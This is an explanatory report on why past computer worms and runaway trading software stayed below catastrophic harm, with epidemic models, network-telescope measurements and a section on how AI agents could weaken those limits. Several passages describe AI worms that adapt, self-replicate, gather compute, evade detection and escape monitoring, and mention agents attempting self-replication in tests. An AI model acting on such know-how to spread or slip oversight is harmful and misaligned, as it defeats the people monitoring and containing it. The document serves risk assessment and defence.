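# What limited the damage from past runaway automation, and which limits would hold for AI agents

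## Runaway automation and five things that limited it

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer spread across the internet in minutes. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a user's help. Each machine infected with Slammer sent out new copies as fast as its connection allowed, and this traffic soon filled the links the worm needed to spread. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because large parts of the network had no bandwidth left.

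Slammer is an example of runaway automation, which is an automated system that keeps acting, or copying itself, beyond what its makers or operators intended. Other examples include trading programs that send unwanted orders and research software that spreads beyond the intended machines. Worms released on purpose, as many are, also count because their makers usually can't control them once they are loose, and the operators of infected machines never agreed to run them.

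None of these accidents has been catastrophic, if the word means harm on a national or global scale that is hard to reverse. NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data in 2017, probably came closest. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, put its worldwide cost at around $10 billion. They cite a Ukrainian official's claim that it wiped a tenth of all computers in Ukraine, half of them beyond recovery. They also cite a finance minister's claim that it cost the country 0.5% of its annual output, but say nobody can verify that figure. If those claims are roughly right, the harm was national in scale, but it was not hard to reverse, because a country can earn back half a percent of its output.

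Why did the damage stay below that line, and would the same limits hold for AI agents, which can plan and act over many steps?

### The five limits

Five limits come up again and again in accounts of these accidents:

- Host saturation is the end of growth when nearly every machine that the program can infect already carries it. Code Red, a worm of 2001, spread quickly and then levelled off as its copies kept hitting machines that were infected already or immune.
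- A self-inflicted crash is a failure of the host or the network under the program's own load or damage. The Morris worm of 1988 piled so many copies of itself onto some machines that they could do no further work at all, as Spafford (2003), in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, recounts.
- Finite capital is the limit set by the money or credit that the runaway system can spend or lose. A faulty trading program at the American brokerage Knight Capital in 2012 could go on trading only while the firm could pay for the trades.
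- Conspicuous symptoms are effects so visible that people notice the fault without looking for it. Slammer knocked whole sites off the internet, and their administrators needed no detector to tell them so.
- A physical bottleneck is a scarce material resource, such as bandwidth, chips or electricity, that caps speed or scale. Slammer ran into one when it filled the network.

Some limits slow a process without stopping it. A shortage of bandwidth slowed Slammer, but the worm still reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slower growth helps only if someone can use the extra time, and with Slammer nobody could. Moore and colleagues note that the earliest filtering of its traffic began long after the worm had infected almost everything it could.

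Finite capital caps the total loss but doesn't slow the program, and a fast program can reach the cap within hours. Host saturation caps the number of machines a worm can infect. At that point the worm stops spreading, but the existing copies keep running. A worm's damage is roughly the number of machines it reaches multiplied by the average harm to each one, and saturation limits only the number of machines.

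A crash stops a runaway program if it takes down every copy before a new one gets out. Often it takes down only some copies, and the rest keep running.

### Limits, outside stops and luck

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes one of the earliest recorded accidents of this kind. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, the two researchers built worms to do useful work on computers that stood idle at night. Each worm had pieces running on separate machines, which kept in touch with each other. If one piece stopped responding, the others found a free machine and loaded a replacement. One evening the researchers left a small worm running on a few computers, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way across the network, so that every new machine crashed as soon as it started the program. Each crash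 left the worm a piece short, so it loaded a replacement onto another machine, which crashed in turn. Some of the computers were in locked rooms where nobody could switch them off.

About a hundred machines were down by the time Shoch and Hupp stopped every running worm with a message sent over the network. They had prepared the message in advance out of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern".

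The crashes were a self-limiting factor, though a poor one in this case. A self-limiting factor is something in the process or its surroundings that caps the damage without anyone deciding to stop it. The message was an outside stop, a deliberate act by a person or institution that ends the process, such as a patch, a shutdown or a trading halt. Accounts of runaway programs often don't distinguish the two. Four of the five limits on the list are self-limiting factors, and the other, conspicuous symptoms, is partly one.

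The Palo Alto worm also stayed harmless because its programmers had left out any code for writing to a disk. They wanted their colleagues to trust them with their machines, and they knew of no case in which the worm had tried to write to a disk. In other accidents, luck rather than restraint limited the damage, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which it was. Slammer, for example, carried no harmful payload, the part of a worm that does something to the machine apart from spreading, and nobody knows whether its author held back or didn't bother. Moore and colleagues thought that a malicious payload would probably have made the effects far more severe. Two of them, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, later estimated that a worst-case worm with a highly destructive payload, aimed at widely used Windows services, could do $50 billion or more in direct damage to the United States, as the newspaper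 Dawn reported in 2004.

Luck also did much to limit the damage from the two big worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry, which encrypted the files on the machines it reached, contained a kill switch, apparently by mistake. The program checked whether a certain web address was live and held back its payload if it was. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address, and the damage slowed to a fraction of what it had been. This was an outside stop, but it was possible only because the attackers had blundered. NotPetya's creators designed it to hurt Ukraine, and the harm elsewhere was spillover. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of either worm, released in 2017, would have cost on the order of $100 billion. They describe their methods as naive extrapolation and warn that the same worms might do less damage today because security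 has improved. Still, their estimate is at least ten times the actual damage, and they attribute the difference to a coding error, a choice of target and the patch that many potential victims had already installed, none of which is among the five limits. They also point out that AI could help attackers avoid such errors in future, which would make luck like WannaCry's one of the first protections to disappear.

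Conspicuous symptoms limit a runaway process only if somebody reads them correctly and has a remedy available. They are a mixed case, because the process produces the symptoms itself but an outside stop limits the damage. People can misread the symptoms. Spafford, a computer security researcher, at first took the Morris worm's overload for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. A correct reading can also come too late, as it did with Slammer, when blocking the traffic relieved the networks but did nothing about the infections. The symptoms may also never appear. Moore and colleagues imagined a version of Slammer that fell silent once it had run out of new machines to infect. They thought that identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days, and that the owners of many infected machines might never have found out.

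### Why a record without catastrophe is weak evidence

We can study only accidents that happened and that we noticed and survived, so decades of worms and trading accidents without a catastrophe may make the limits look more reliable than they are.

A separate literature on natural disasters covers the survival part. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not by itself show that planet-wrecking events are extremely rare, because observers could only ever find that life on their own planet had survived.

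*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem (2007)* puts the same point into a toy model. Let P be the probability that a given catastrophe happens and Q the probability that humans survive it if it does. Someone alive today can look back and ask whether it happened. By Bayes' rule the probability that it did, given that there is someone to ask, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

which is smaller than P whenever Q is less than 1. Suppose the catastrophe was as likely as a coin toss and humans had one chance in ten of living through it. Survivors would then find traces of it only about 9% of the time, and if they took their own history as a guide they would badly underestimate the danger.

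This argument applies only to outcomes that would leave few or no observers, so it matters little for most of the harms at issue with runaway software. A worm that cost $100 billion would leave plenty of people to write reports about it, so its absence from the record is evidence about how likely such a worm is.

There are also more ordinary reasons to be cautious about the whole record. The sample is small. If every serious runaway had a one-in-twenty chance of ending in national disaster, a run of thirty without one would still happen about a fifth of the time (0.95 to the thirtieth power is 0.21). A clean record of that length therefore can't rule out a risk that most people would call intolerable. The record also over-represents programs with conspicuous symptoms, because those are the ones people caught, and this makes such symptoms look more dependable than they are. Finally, some of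 the clean record is luck, which can't be relied on in the next case.

The doomsday paper avoids its version of this problem by using the dates at which planets formed, which survival does not distort. There is no equally clean evidence for software. The closest substitute is to find out why a limit held, which a count of past non-catastrophes cannot show. If growth ended because the vulnerable machines ran out, for example, we can ask whether a new program's supply of machines is finite in the same way.

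### What is different about an AI agent

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents (2026)* defines an AI agent as a system that carries out a task described in ordinary language through a sequence of actions, with a language model deciding the actions, their order and their number during the run. An agent doing a financial analyst's work might query a database, fetch market prices, run a calculation and email the result. Tasks can take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. An agent can take these steps, rather than just describe them as an ordinary chatbot would, because its developers have given it direct access to tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. *The Law of Stop (2026)* stresses that this autonomy comes in degrees, from systems that propose an action for a person to approve to systems that run continuously and that a person can at most override.

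Three differences between an agent of the high-end sort and a worm like Slammer bear on the five limits.

An agent can change its method. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that every worm so far has carried a fixed set of flaws to exploit, chosen in advance by its author, and that patching those flaws was enough to interrupt it. They built an experimental worm around a language model, which worked out an approach to each machine it met and revised it after a failure. The susceptible population of such a worm, the set of machines it can infect, is not fixed at release. Host saturation would still happen at some point, but counting the machines that lack a particular patch would not predict that point. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) adds that an AI worm could adapt to evade detection and persist while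 defenders respond, so conspicuous symptoms might also limit it less.

A classic worm uses only what its host offers, but an agent can also seek resources it lacks, such as computing time, access or money. The program that Guan and colleagues built ran its language model on machines it had taken over, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing, and finite capital didn't limit that part of the operation. An agent that can do this may not do it without being told to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they treat a propensity to behave that way as a separate condition from the capability. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK's AI Security Institute saw measured self-replication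 ability rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Agents in other controlled tests had made attempts, typically when something specific in the situation prompted them.

The last difference, which favours defenders, is that an agent needs far more computing power than a worm. Slammer's entire program was 376 bytes long, and any machine it infected could send it on. A working copy of an AI agent needs a language model or a connection to one, and the model needs a graphics processor (GPU), a specialised chip that many computers lack. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, infected machines without a suitable chip had to send their queries to infected machines that had one. Hardware requirements hardly limited past worms, and how much they limit agents depends on how small a capable model can be. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight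 model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and it fitted on a single GPU. Earlier studies had dismissed models of that size as too weak for the job. Because the model ran on captured machines, no company could have cut off the agent's access to it.

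## Mathematical models of where a worm stops growing

Any program that copies itself needs machines to run on. Code Red needed web servers without a certain patch, and an AI agent may need machines with a GPU. Researchers have used equations from epidemiology to work out how quickly a worm runs out of machines to infect, and what might stop its growth sooner.

### The S-shaped curve

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, built a simple model to explain Code Red. Suppose that N machines on the internet are vulnerable and that a share i of them already carries the worm. Each infected machine tries addresses at random. At the start almost every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean, so it infects K new machines per hour. Later a share i of the vulnerable machines it finds already carry the worm, and it infects only K(1 − i) new ones per hour.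 With Ni machines doing this, there are NiK(1 − i) new infections per hour. Dividing by N gives the growth of the infected share:

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

This is the logistic equation. While i is close to zero, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. Growth is fastest when half the machines carry the worm. After that the copies waste more and more of their attempts on each other, and the curve bends over towards the ceiling of N machines, so that on a graph it looks like a stretched S. The solution is

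i = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has half its hosts. If it starts on one machine, T comes about ln N / K after the release. Most of that time passes while the worm is still rare, since growing from one machine to a thousand takes as long as growing from a thousand to a million.

Staniford and colleagues assume that N is fixed, that K is the same for every machine, that targets are random and that an infected machine stays infected. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions is strictly true. With K at 1.8 per hour, the curve was still a reasonable first fit to Code Red's attempts on one company's network in July 2001.

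### Code Red and Slammer as worked examples

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives doubling times of about 37 minutes for Code Red, which infected some 359,000 machines, and 8.5 seconds for Slammer (also called Sapphire), which infected at least 75,000. A doubling time of 37 minutes makes the growth rate K about 1.12 per hour. The natural logarithm of 359,000 is 12.8, so a worm starting on one machine would infect half of the 359,000 machines after 12.8/1.12, or 11.4 hours.

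For Slammer, K is 4.9 per minute and ln 75,000 is 11.2, which puts the halfway mark at 2.3 minutes. Going from half to 90% takes another ln 9 / K, or 27 seconds, so the worm would reach 90% after about 2.7 minutes. The real Slammer was probably slower, because it ran short of bandwidth. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* show it behaving like a classic random-scanning worm for only about the first 40 seconds.

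The Code Red example errs in the other direction, since its figure of 11.4 hours is too long. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that the fast version of the worm broke out at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. The curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted passes the halfway mark just before 17:00, roughly seven hours later.

The likely reason is that 37 minutes is the time an infected machine takes to make one copy, at about 1.6 copies per hour, and not the time the total takes to double. The total doubles sooner because the new copies also make copies. The same thing seems to have happened with Slammer. Moore and colleagues treat a rate of 7 infections per minute as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds, but in the logistic model that rate means doubling every 5.9 seconds. A later paper on very fast worms, excerpted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*, calls the 8.5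 seconds a "time constant", the usual name for 1/K.

The table gives both readings.

| Worm and reading | K | Doubling time | Time per copy (1/K) | Half infected | 90% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 37 minutes as doubling time | 1.12 per hour | 37 min | 53 min | 11.4 h | 13.3 h |
| Code Red, fitted rate | 1.8 per hour | 23 min | 33 min | 7.1 h | 8.3 h |
| Slammer, 8.5 seconds as doubling time | 4.9 per minute | 8.5 s | 12 s | 2.3 min | 2.7 min |
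| Slammer, stated rate | 7 per minute | 5.9 s | 8.6 s | 1.6 min | 1.9 min |

For Slammer the choice shifts the result by less than a minute, which would have made no difference to anyone trying to respond.

### A larger supply of machines also speeds up the worm

Staniford and colleagues remark that the speed of the takeover depends only on K and not on the number of machines. That is right for a given K, but under random scanning K itself depends on the number of machines. The internet of the time had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a random address belonged to a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32. If an infected machine tries s addresses per hour, then

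K = sN / 2^32

as Chen, Gao and Kwiat, in *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, write it. Doubling the susceptible population therefore doubles the ceiling and also doubles K, which almost halves the time the worm needs to reach half of its hosts. A flaw in common software is worse than a flaw in rare software on both counts.

Rare software used to have some protection because a worm would take so long to find the machines running it. Moore and colleagues think Slammer ended this. They argue that a worm that can infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour, and that few administrators would have reacted by then.

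The formula can also be used to check Slammer's rate, but it doesn't settle which reading in the table is right, because the number of vulnerable machines is uncertain. Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second during the early growth. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, which is a lower bound, K is 4.2 per minute, close to the slower reading. With 120,000, a figure that other researchers have used, K is 6.7 per minute, close to the faster one.

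### When crashes alone would stop a worm

In the model so far, every copy of the worm keeps running indefinitely. Suppose instead that a copy runs for an average time L before its host crashes or someone removes the copy. Early in the outbreak, it makes K × L further copies on average in that time. If K × L is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and the worm dies out.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, prove an exact condition for a worm to die out, which applies to the early phase, while clean machines are still plentiful. They model the worm as a branching process, in which each infected machine infects a random number of others. The worm is certain to die out if and only if that number averages no more than one. From this they derive a limit on how many addresses a machine may contact, which is 11,930 for Code Red and 35,791 for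 Slammer. They calculate that with a limit of 10,000, Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 machines with 99% probability.

Crashes can enforce such a limit and make the worm die out only if hosts survive, on average, for no longer than 1/K, the time per copy in the table. This is about 12 seconds for Slammer and 53 minutes for Code Red, or 9 seconds and 33 minutes on the faster reading. The address limits give similar but not identical answers. At 4,000 addresses per second, a Slammer host would reach its limit of 35,791 addresses in nine seconds. At the roughly 11 per second that Moore, Shannon and claffy observed for Code Red, a host would reach its limit of 11,930 in 18 minutes. The Code Red threshold is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but it is still around a hundred times longer than Slammer's.

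A machine that fails within ten seconds can hardly be counted as a host. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw, crashed machines running Windows NT instead of infecting them, so those machines were never part of its susceptible population. Crashes can more easily limit a program that spreads slowly. If an AI agent needed an hour to set up each replica, a working copy of itself with whatever it needs to go on acting, an average survival of less than an hour would be enough to end the spread. An hour is long enough for overload to build up and for a person to notice it.

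Crashes limit a worm much less if they come slightly too late. If each copy makes two more before its host crashes permanently, then according to the standard epidemic equations the worm eventually reaches about 80% of the vulnerable machines, with no more than about 15% running it at any one time. The low peak helps if the concern is what the running copies might do together, but most of the vulnerable machines still crash.

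If the machines come back clean but still vulnerable, the worm settles at a steady 1 − 1/(KL) of the population. In an example from Chen and colleagues with five copies per lifetime (KL = 5), this level is 80%. Their own model, in which a new copy must complete one time step before it can spread, gives only 47.5%. The level at which host loss caps a worm can therefore depend considerably on details of timing.

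Chance can also end a worm's spread early on. In the branching model, a worm that averages two copies per host dies out about one time in five if it starts on a single machine, but less than once in a million times if it starts on ten at once.

### Patching and congestion

Code Red's attempts on monitored networks declined from about 20:00 UTC on 19 July until midnight, when the worm stopped by design. The logistic curve cannot reproduce this decline because it levels off without falling. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) tries to account for the decline by including the cleaning and patching of machines, and the slowing of the worm's search as its own traffic overloaded some routers.

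Their two-factor model sorts the N machines into four groups. S are still susceptible, I are infectious, R were infectious until someone cleaned or disconnected them, and Q had protection before the worm reached them. The equations are:

- dR/dt = γI
- dQ/dt = μS(I + R)
- β = β₀(1 − I/N)^η
- dI/dt = (βS − γ)I

Here βN corresponds to K. People remove a constant share γ of the infectious machines per unit of time. Patching starts slowly and speeds up as the number of past and present infections grows, because more people have heard of the worm. The exponent η determines how strongly congestion slows the search. Zou and colleagues set it to 3, so a worm running on half of all the machines would spread at an eighth of its original rate.

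The number of running copies rises as long as βS is greater than γ. This is the same threshold as in the crash case, except that β and S now both shrink as the outbreak goes on. With the values that Zou and colleagues chose to match Code Red, an infected machine would at first have made 16 copies of the worm before anyone cleaned it up, so cleanup alone was far from enough to stop the worm. The number of running copies began to fall only when new infections, patching and congestion had together reduced the number of copies each infected machine made to one.

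On this account, Code Red had infected only about 60% of the susceptible machines by 19:00 UTC, whereas on the simple model it had infected nearly all of them by then. The decline in infection attempts is good evidence that removal mattered. By midnight, more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had stopped making them. The 60% figure is less certain, because Zou and colleagues chose their parameters to match the observed curve and admit that they cannot determine them in advance.

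Code Red's return on 1 August gives them some support. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of about 0.7 to it and, since the program was the same, inferred that the number of vulnerable machines was a little under 40% of what it had been in July. Yet Moore, Shannon and claffy counted about 275,000 infected addresses on that first day, only a quarter fewer than in July. If the July outbreak had infected nearly every vulnerable machine, the count should have fallen much further. The smaller drop fits better with July having left many vulnerable machines uninfected, although address counts and fitted rates are both too rough to prove it.

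A flattening growth curve does not show why a worm's spread slowed. Code Red is a standard example of host saturation, but the two-factor model attributes part of its slowdown to a physical bottleneck (the routers) and an outside stop (the patching). Someone who read the curve as pure saturation would rely too much on that limit.

Zou and colleagues conclude that human countermeasures play a major role no matter how fast a worm spreads. The next year, Slammer infected almost all the machines it could infect before anyone began to filter its traffic. Patching can slow a worm's spread only if people learn of the worm while many machines are still uninfected.

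### The worst-case worm

These equations describe how many machines a worm infects, but not what it does to them. Slammer's creators "could have made a slightly larger version" that erased hard drives, Nicholas Weaver said in an announcement from SDSC, a supercomputer centre in San Diego. That version could have reached about as many machines, because the real worm had nearly finished spreading within ten minutes and erasing the drives later would not have slowed it.

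*A Worst-Case Worm* (Weaver and Vern Paxson, 2004) estimates that a destructive worm aimed at common Windows services could cause $50 billion in damage. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, calls the calculation crude and says it was meant to help society judge how seriously to take the threat and how much to invest against it. A post on a network operators' mailing list, *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gives the range as $52 billion to $103 billion.

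Moore, Shannon and claffy cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for Code Red and its later strains. Taken at face value, the worst case is 20 to 40 times as bad. That gap comes from what the people who wrote real worms chose to attack and do to the machines, or perhaps from what they were able to do, and none of the five limits explains it. It is hard to say how much of the gap was due to restraint, because a more common target would have raised the damage even with a harmless payload.

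The damage figures are also very uncertain. A total of $2.6 billion over 359,000 machines is about $7,000 each, which is a lot for a worm that a reboot removed, even allowing for the later strains. The mailing-list post also quotes estimates from the firm Mi2g of $37.1 billion for the Sobig worm and $22.6 billion for MyDoom. If those were right, ordinary worms had already come close to the worst case, and restraint had prevented rather little damage. The poster doubted such totals because many owners regularly rebuild their Windows computers anyway, so a worm may add less to their costs than it seems.

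It seems fair to guess that restraint and choice of target together reduced the damage by a factor of ten or more. Halstead and Righetti's estimates for the worms of 2017 suggest a gap of similar size, but the figure is still a guess. Defenders can't count on either limit when an attacker wants to do as much harm as possible.

### What an adaptive attacker would change

An attacker who knows more about the targets can avoid much of the waste of random search. Staniford and colleagues simulated worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm with a head start and better coordination between its copies infected almost all of them in roughly 15 minutes, while one resembling Code Red took hours. They argue that a worm that knew nearly all its targets beforehand could finish in less than thirty seconds. In that case K = sN/2^32 no longer holds, and rare software loses its remaining protection,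 because the worm doesn't have to search the whole internet to find it.

Searching non-randomly doesn't always help the attacker, though. Code Red II preferred addresses close to the machine it was on. Staniford and colleagues thought this had worked well, since vulnerable machines tend to cluster and a worm that gets past a firewall can then spread quickly behind it. In Chen and colleagues' model, however, a worm using this strategy spread more slowly than one scanning at random. When a worm reaches some machines more readily than others, a single K can't describe the outbreak, and the result depends on where the vulnerable machines are.

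The assumption of a fixed population fails if the attacker can find new ways in. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, seems to have had at least five ways of spreading and stayed on the internet for months, but its author had chosen those methods in advance. With an adaptive worm like the one that Guan and colleagues built, the population N can grow during the outbreak, and under random scanning K grows with it. The curve might flatten as one method runs out and climb again when the worm finds another, so an early plateau would not show how far the worm will eventually spread.

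An attacker might also slow the worm down. Staniford and colleagues describe a type of worm that travels only with the ordinary traffic between machines, so its communications look almost normal. They thought such a worm could take over more than 10 million machines. It would put little load on its hosts or the network, and its symptoms would be faint, which weakens three of the five limits.

Because the threshold applies to K multiplied by L, a worm that copies itself a hundred times more slowly can spread just as far if each copy lasts a hundred times longer. At a hundredth of Code Red's fitted rate, a worm would need about a month to reach half of 359,000 machines, and each copy would have to go unnoticed for a little over two days on average.

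## Measurements of worms on the live internet

Researchers study a worm's spread by monitoring unused internet addresses, because nobody can watch every computer on the internet. Most of the figures behind the models of Code Red and Slammer come from this monitoring.

### How a network telescope works

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that traffic can reach but that few or no computers use, so hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send data there. A worm that picks its targets at random will still send packets there. Packets are the small units in which data crosses the internet, and each one carries the address of the machine that sent it. Researchers count the sender addresses to estimate how many machines the worm has infected, and they count the packets to estimate how fast it is searching for targets.

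The size of the block matters a great deal. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked out how long an infected machine can go unnoticed. If the telescope covers a share p of all addresses and the machine tries r random addresses per second, the chance that at least one packet has arrived after T seconds is

1 − (1 − p)^(rT)

and the average wait for the first packet is 1/(rp) seconds. The largest telescopes cover 1/256 of the address space, or about 16.8 million addresses. A machine trying ten addresses per second, roughly the pace of Code Red, would show up there after 26 seconds on average. With a telescope of 65,536 addresses the average wait is 1.8 hours, and with one of 256 addresses it is 19 days. In a simulated outbreak of a worm like Code Red, the count from the largest telescope lay right on top of the true curve, while the count from the one with 65,536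 addresses lagged behind and lost the S shape.

Packet counts work better on small telescopes because every infected machine adds to them. But in the standard model they depend only on the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the search rate of each, so a worm with ten times as many vulnerable machines, each searching at a tenth of the speed, can leave the same trace. The growth rate K depends on the same product, so researchers can measure K more easily than the number of vulnerable machines.

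### What telescopes miss

A machine that tries ten random addresses and then stops has less than a 4% chance of sending a packet to any given network telescope, even one of the largest. A worm that doesn't choose addresses at random may send a telescope almost no packets. Code Red II aimed only one attempt in eight at a random address and the rest at addresses near the infected machine's own. Moore, Shannon and claffy saw no change in the traffic at their telescope when it was released, although the security firm Arbor Networks later measured three attempts by Code Red II for every one by the original worm.

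Counting addresses is also a poor way to count machines. Many home computers got a new address each time they connected, so one infection could appear as several. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, two million addresses sent out Code Red, but no more than 143,000 did so in any ten-minute period. A whole office can also share one address, so several infections can appear as one. Moore, Shannon and claffy conclude that address counts are inaccurate over periods longer than 24 hours.

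The instruments tended to fail when they were most needed. On 19 July 2001, a campus filter meant to relieve congestion from Code Red cut off the main network telescope close to the peak of the outbreak, and the researchers had to continue with coarser backup data. The most accurate record of Slammer has a gap that begins about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, almost exactly when the simple model predicts that the worm would have reached 90% of its hosts. During the Witty outbreak of 2004, the worm's traffic overwhelmed the telescope's connection. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) used the worm's code to work out what each infected machine must have sent, compared this with what had arrived, and found that the lost packets had made earlier estimates of the search rate systematically too low.

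An AI agent that studied each target before acting would make few or no random attempts, so the method that produced the best data on past worms might not record its spread at all.

### Code Red and host saturation

The first version of Code Red, released on 12 July 2001, spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. Most copies therefore kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. A version without the mistake began spreading a week later. Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones per minute at the peak.

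The July outbreak does not clearly show host saturation. Growth was already slowing when the worm reached its programmed stop at midnight, but Moore, Shannon and claffy believe that it would otherwise have infected more machines. The second outbreak, on 1 August, had no such stop that day. New infections peaked at just under 30,000 in the hour after 14:00 UTC and stayed above 20,000 per hour until 17:00. The pace then dropped because almost every machine the worm could infect already carried it. Patching may also have contributed, as the two-factor model suggests it did in July, but the August outbreak is still probably the clearest measured case of host saturation.

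Code Red could infect so many machines because their owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft published on 26 June, more than three weeks before the large July outbreak. From 24 July, Moore, Shannon and claffy tested a random 10,000 of the machines infected in July every day to see whether they had been patched. For the rest of the month the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% per day, despite national news coverage and wide predictions that the worm would return. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after Code Red returned. By 14 August it was 66% in Britain and 13% in China.

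Host saturation therefore ended Code Red's growth but left most of the vulnerable machines open to the next worm. Restarting a computer removed Code Red but not the flaw it exploited, and some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. When Code Red II arrived on 4 August, much of the same population was still vulnerable.

Code Red also disrupted devices it could not infect. It crashed or restarted some routers, modems and printers by sending them a request they could not handle. The count of 359,000 does not include these devices.

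### Slammer and bandwidth as a physical bottleneck

Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, but it spread about a hundred times faster. A copy of Code Red had to wait for each target to reply before trying the next. Slammer's 376 bytes fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed tried 26,000 addresses per second, compared with about 11 for a typical Code Red host.

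The doubling every 8.5 seconds didn't last. After about three minutes, the worm's scanning rate levelled off at more than 55 million addresses per second across the whole internet. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour. They regard this as a lower bound because, with errors in the worm's random-number generator, some copies never tried any address the researchers were monitoring.

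With enough bandwidth, the 75,000 infected machines would have sent 300 million scans per second at the early average of 4,000 each, more than five times the observed peak of 55 million. The shape of the curve also suggests that bandwidth was the limit. Growth slows gradually when a worm runs out of machines to infect, but Slammer's traffic followed the logistic model very closely up to a certain point and then flattened abruptly.

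Under the simple model, Slammer should have reached 90% of its hosts after 2.7 minutes, but Moore and colleagues put the real time at roughly ten. A rough calculation suggests that shared links can explain only part of this gap. It assumes that the worm grew as the model predicts until it was trying 55 million addresses per second, then held that rate. The worm would hit this limit after about two minutes, with nearly a fifth of its hosts infected. From then on, new copies would add no speed because they could only take bandwidth from the others. Reaching 90% would take another 2.7 minutes, for a total of a little under five.

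Failing networks could explain some of the remaining five minutes. Some networks shut down under the load, which would have cut off any vulnerable machines inside them. Moore and colleagues found that the spread varied from site to site for this reason. The last machines infected were presumably those behind the worst connections, and a single limit for the whole internet does not account for them.

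The gap may also be smaller than it appears. Telescopes could not time the infection of individual machines, so Moore and colleagues inferred the worm's progress from its search rate, and "more than 90 percent within 10 minutes" is strictly an upper bound on the time taken. They write that at 55 million attempts per second the worm would cover 90% of the internet in a little more than ten minutes. Purely random search at that rate would take only three minutes if every packet arrived (2^32 × ln 10 / 55 million is 180 seconds). Their ten-minute estimate may allow for lost packets, or they may just have been cautious. The shortage of bandwidth therefore seems to have delayed Slammer by between two and seven minutes.

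That delay was too short for anyone to act, although many sites had filters in place within an hour. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because its packets were distinctive and hardly any important traffic used the same channel. Moore and colleagues think the filters could have done more harm than the worm if Slammer had attacked a common service such as the web.

The full links were also the main cause of the damage. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes the large majority of the disruptions to infected machines that flooded their own site's connection or crashed its network equipment. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. A physical bottleneck slows a runaway program by making it compete for a resource, but everyone else who depends on that resource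 must compete for it too.

Moore and colleagues expected later worms of this design to run into the same limit unless the worms' writers slowed them down. A program that sends little traffic, as a careful AI agent might, would never reach that limit.

### Witty and the damage to its own hosts

Witty appeared on 19 March 2004 and infected computers running firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems. CAIDA (2004), the San Diego research centre that operates one of the largest network telescopes, describes it as the first widespread worm with a destructive payload. Each copy alternated between sending 20,000 packets and trying to overwrite a small, random piece of a disk, continuing until someone restarted the machine or the damage crashed it. If a worm can stop its own spread by crashing the machines it infects, Witty should have been likely to do so.

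eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* quotes a prediction by the security firm LURHQ that the Witty worm would eventually die out and take all the affected systems with it. But the damage to infected machines came much too late to protect others. Witty peaked after about 45 minutes, by which time it had infected most of the roughly 12,000 machines it could reach. Half of the infected machines were still active twelve hours after the worm's release.

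The damage Witty did to its hosts would have stopped the worm only if it had disabled the average host before that host infected another machine. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, a copy of Witty had to send about 360,000 packets to find one, or 18 rounds of 20,000. Most rounds did no damage, because the worm chose at random which disk number to overwrite and usually picked one the machine didn't have. Based on Kumar and colleagues' description, a computer with a single disk would have had data overwritten in about one round out of eight, so it would have lost only about two small pieces of data by the time it passed the worm on.

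At the sending rates that CAIDA measured, those 18 rounds took between 6 and 17 minutes. Hosts would have had to fail within that time for the spread to stop, but half of them lasted at least forty times as long.

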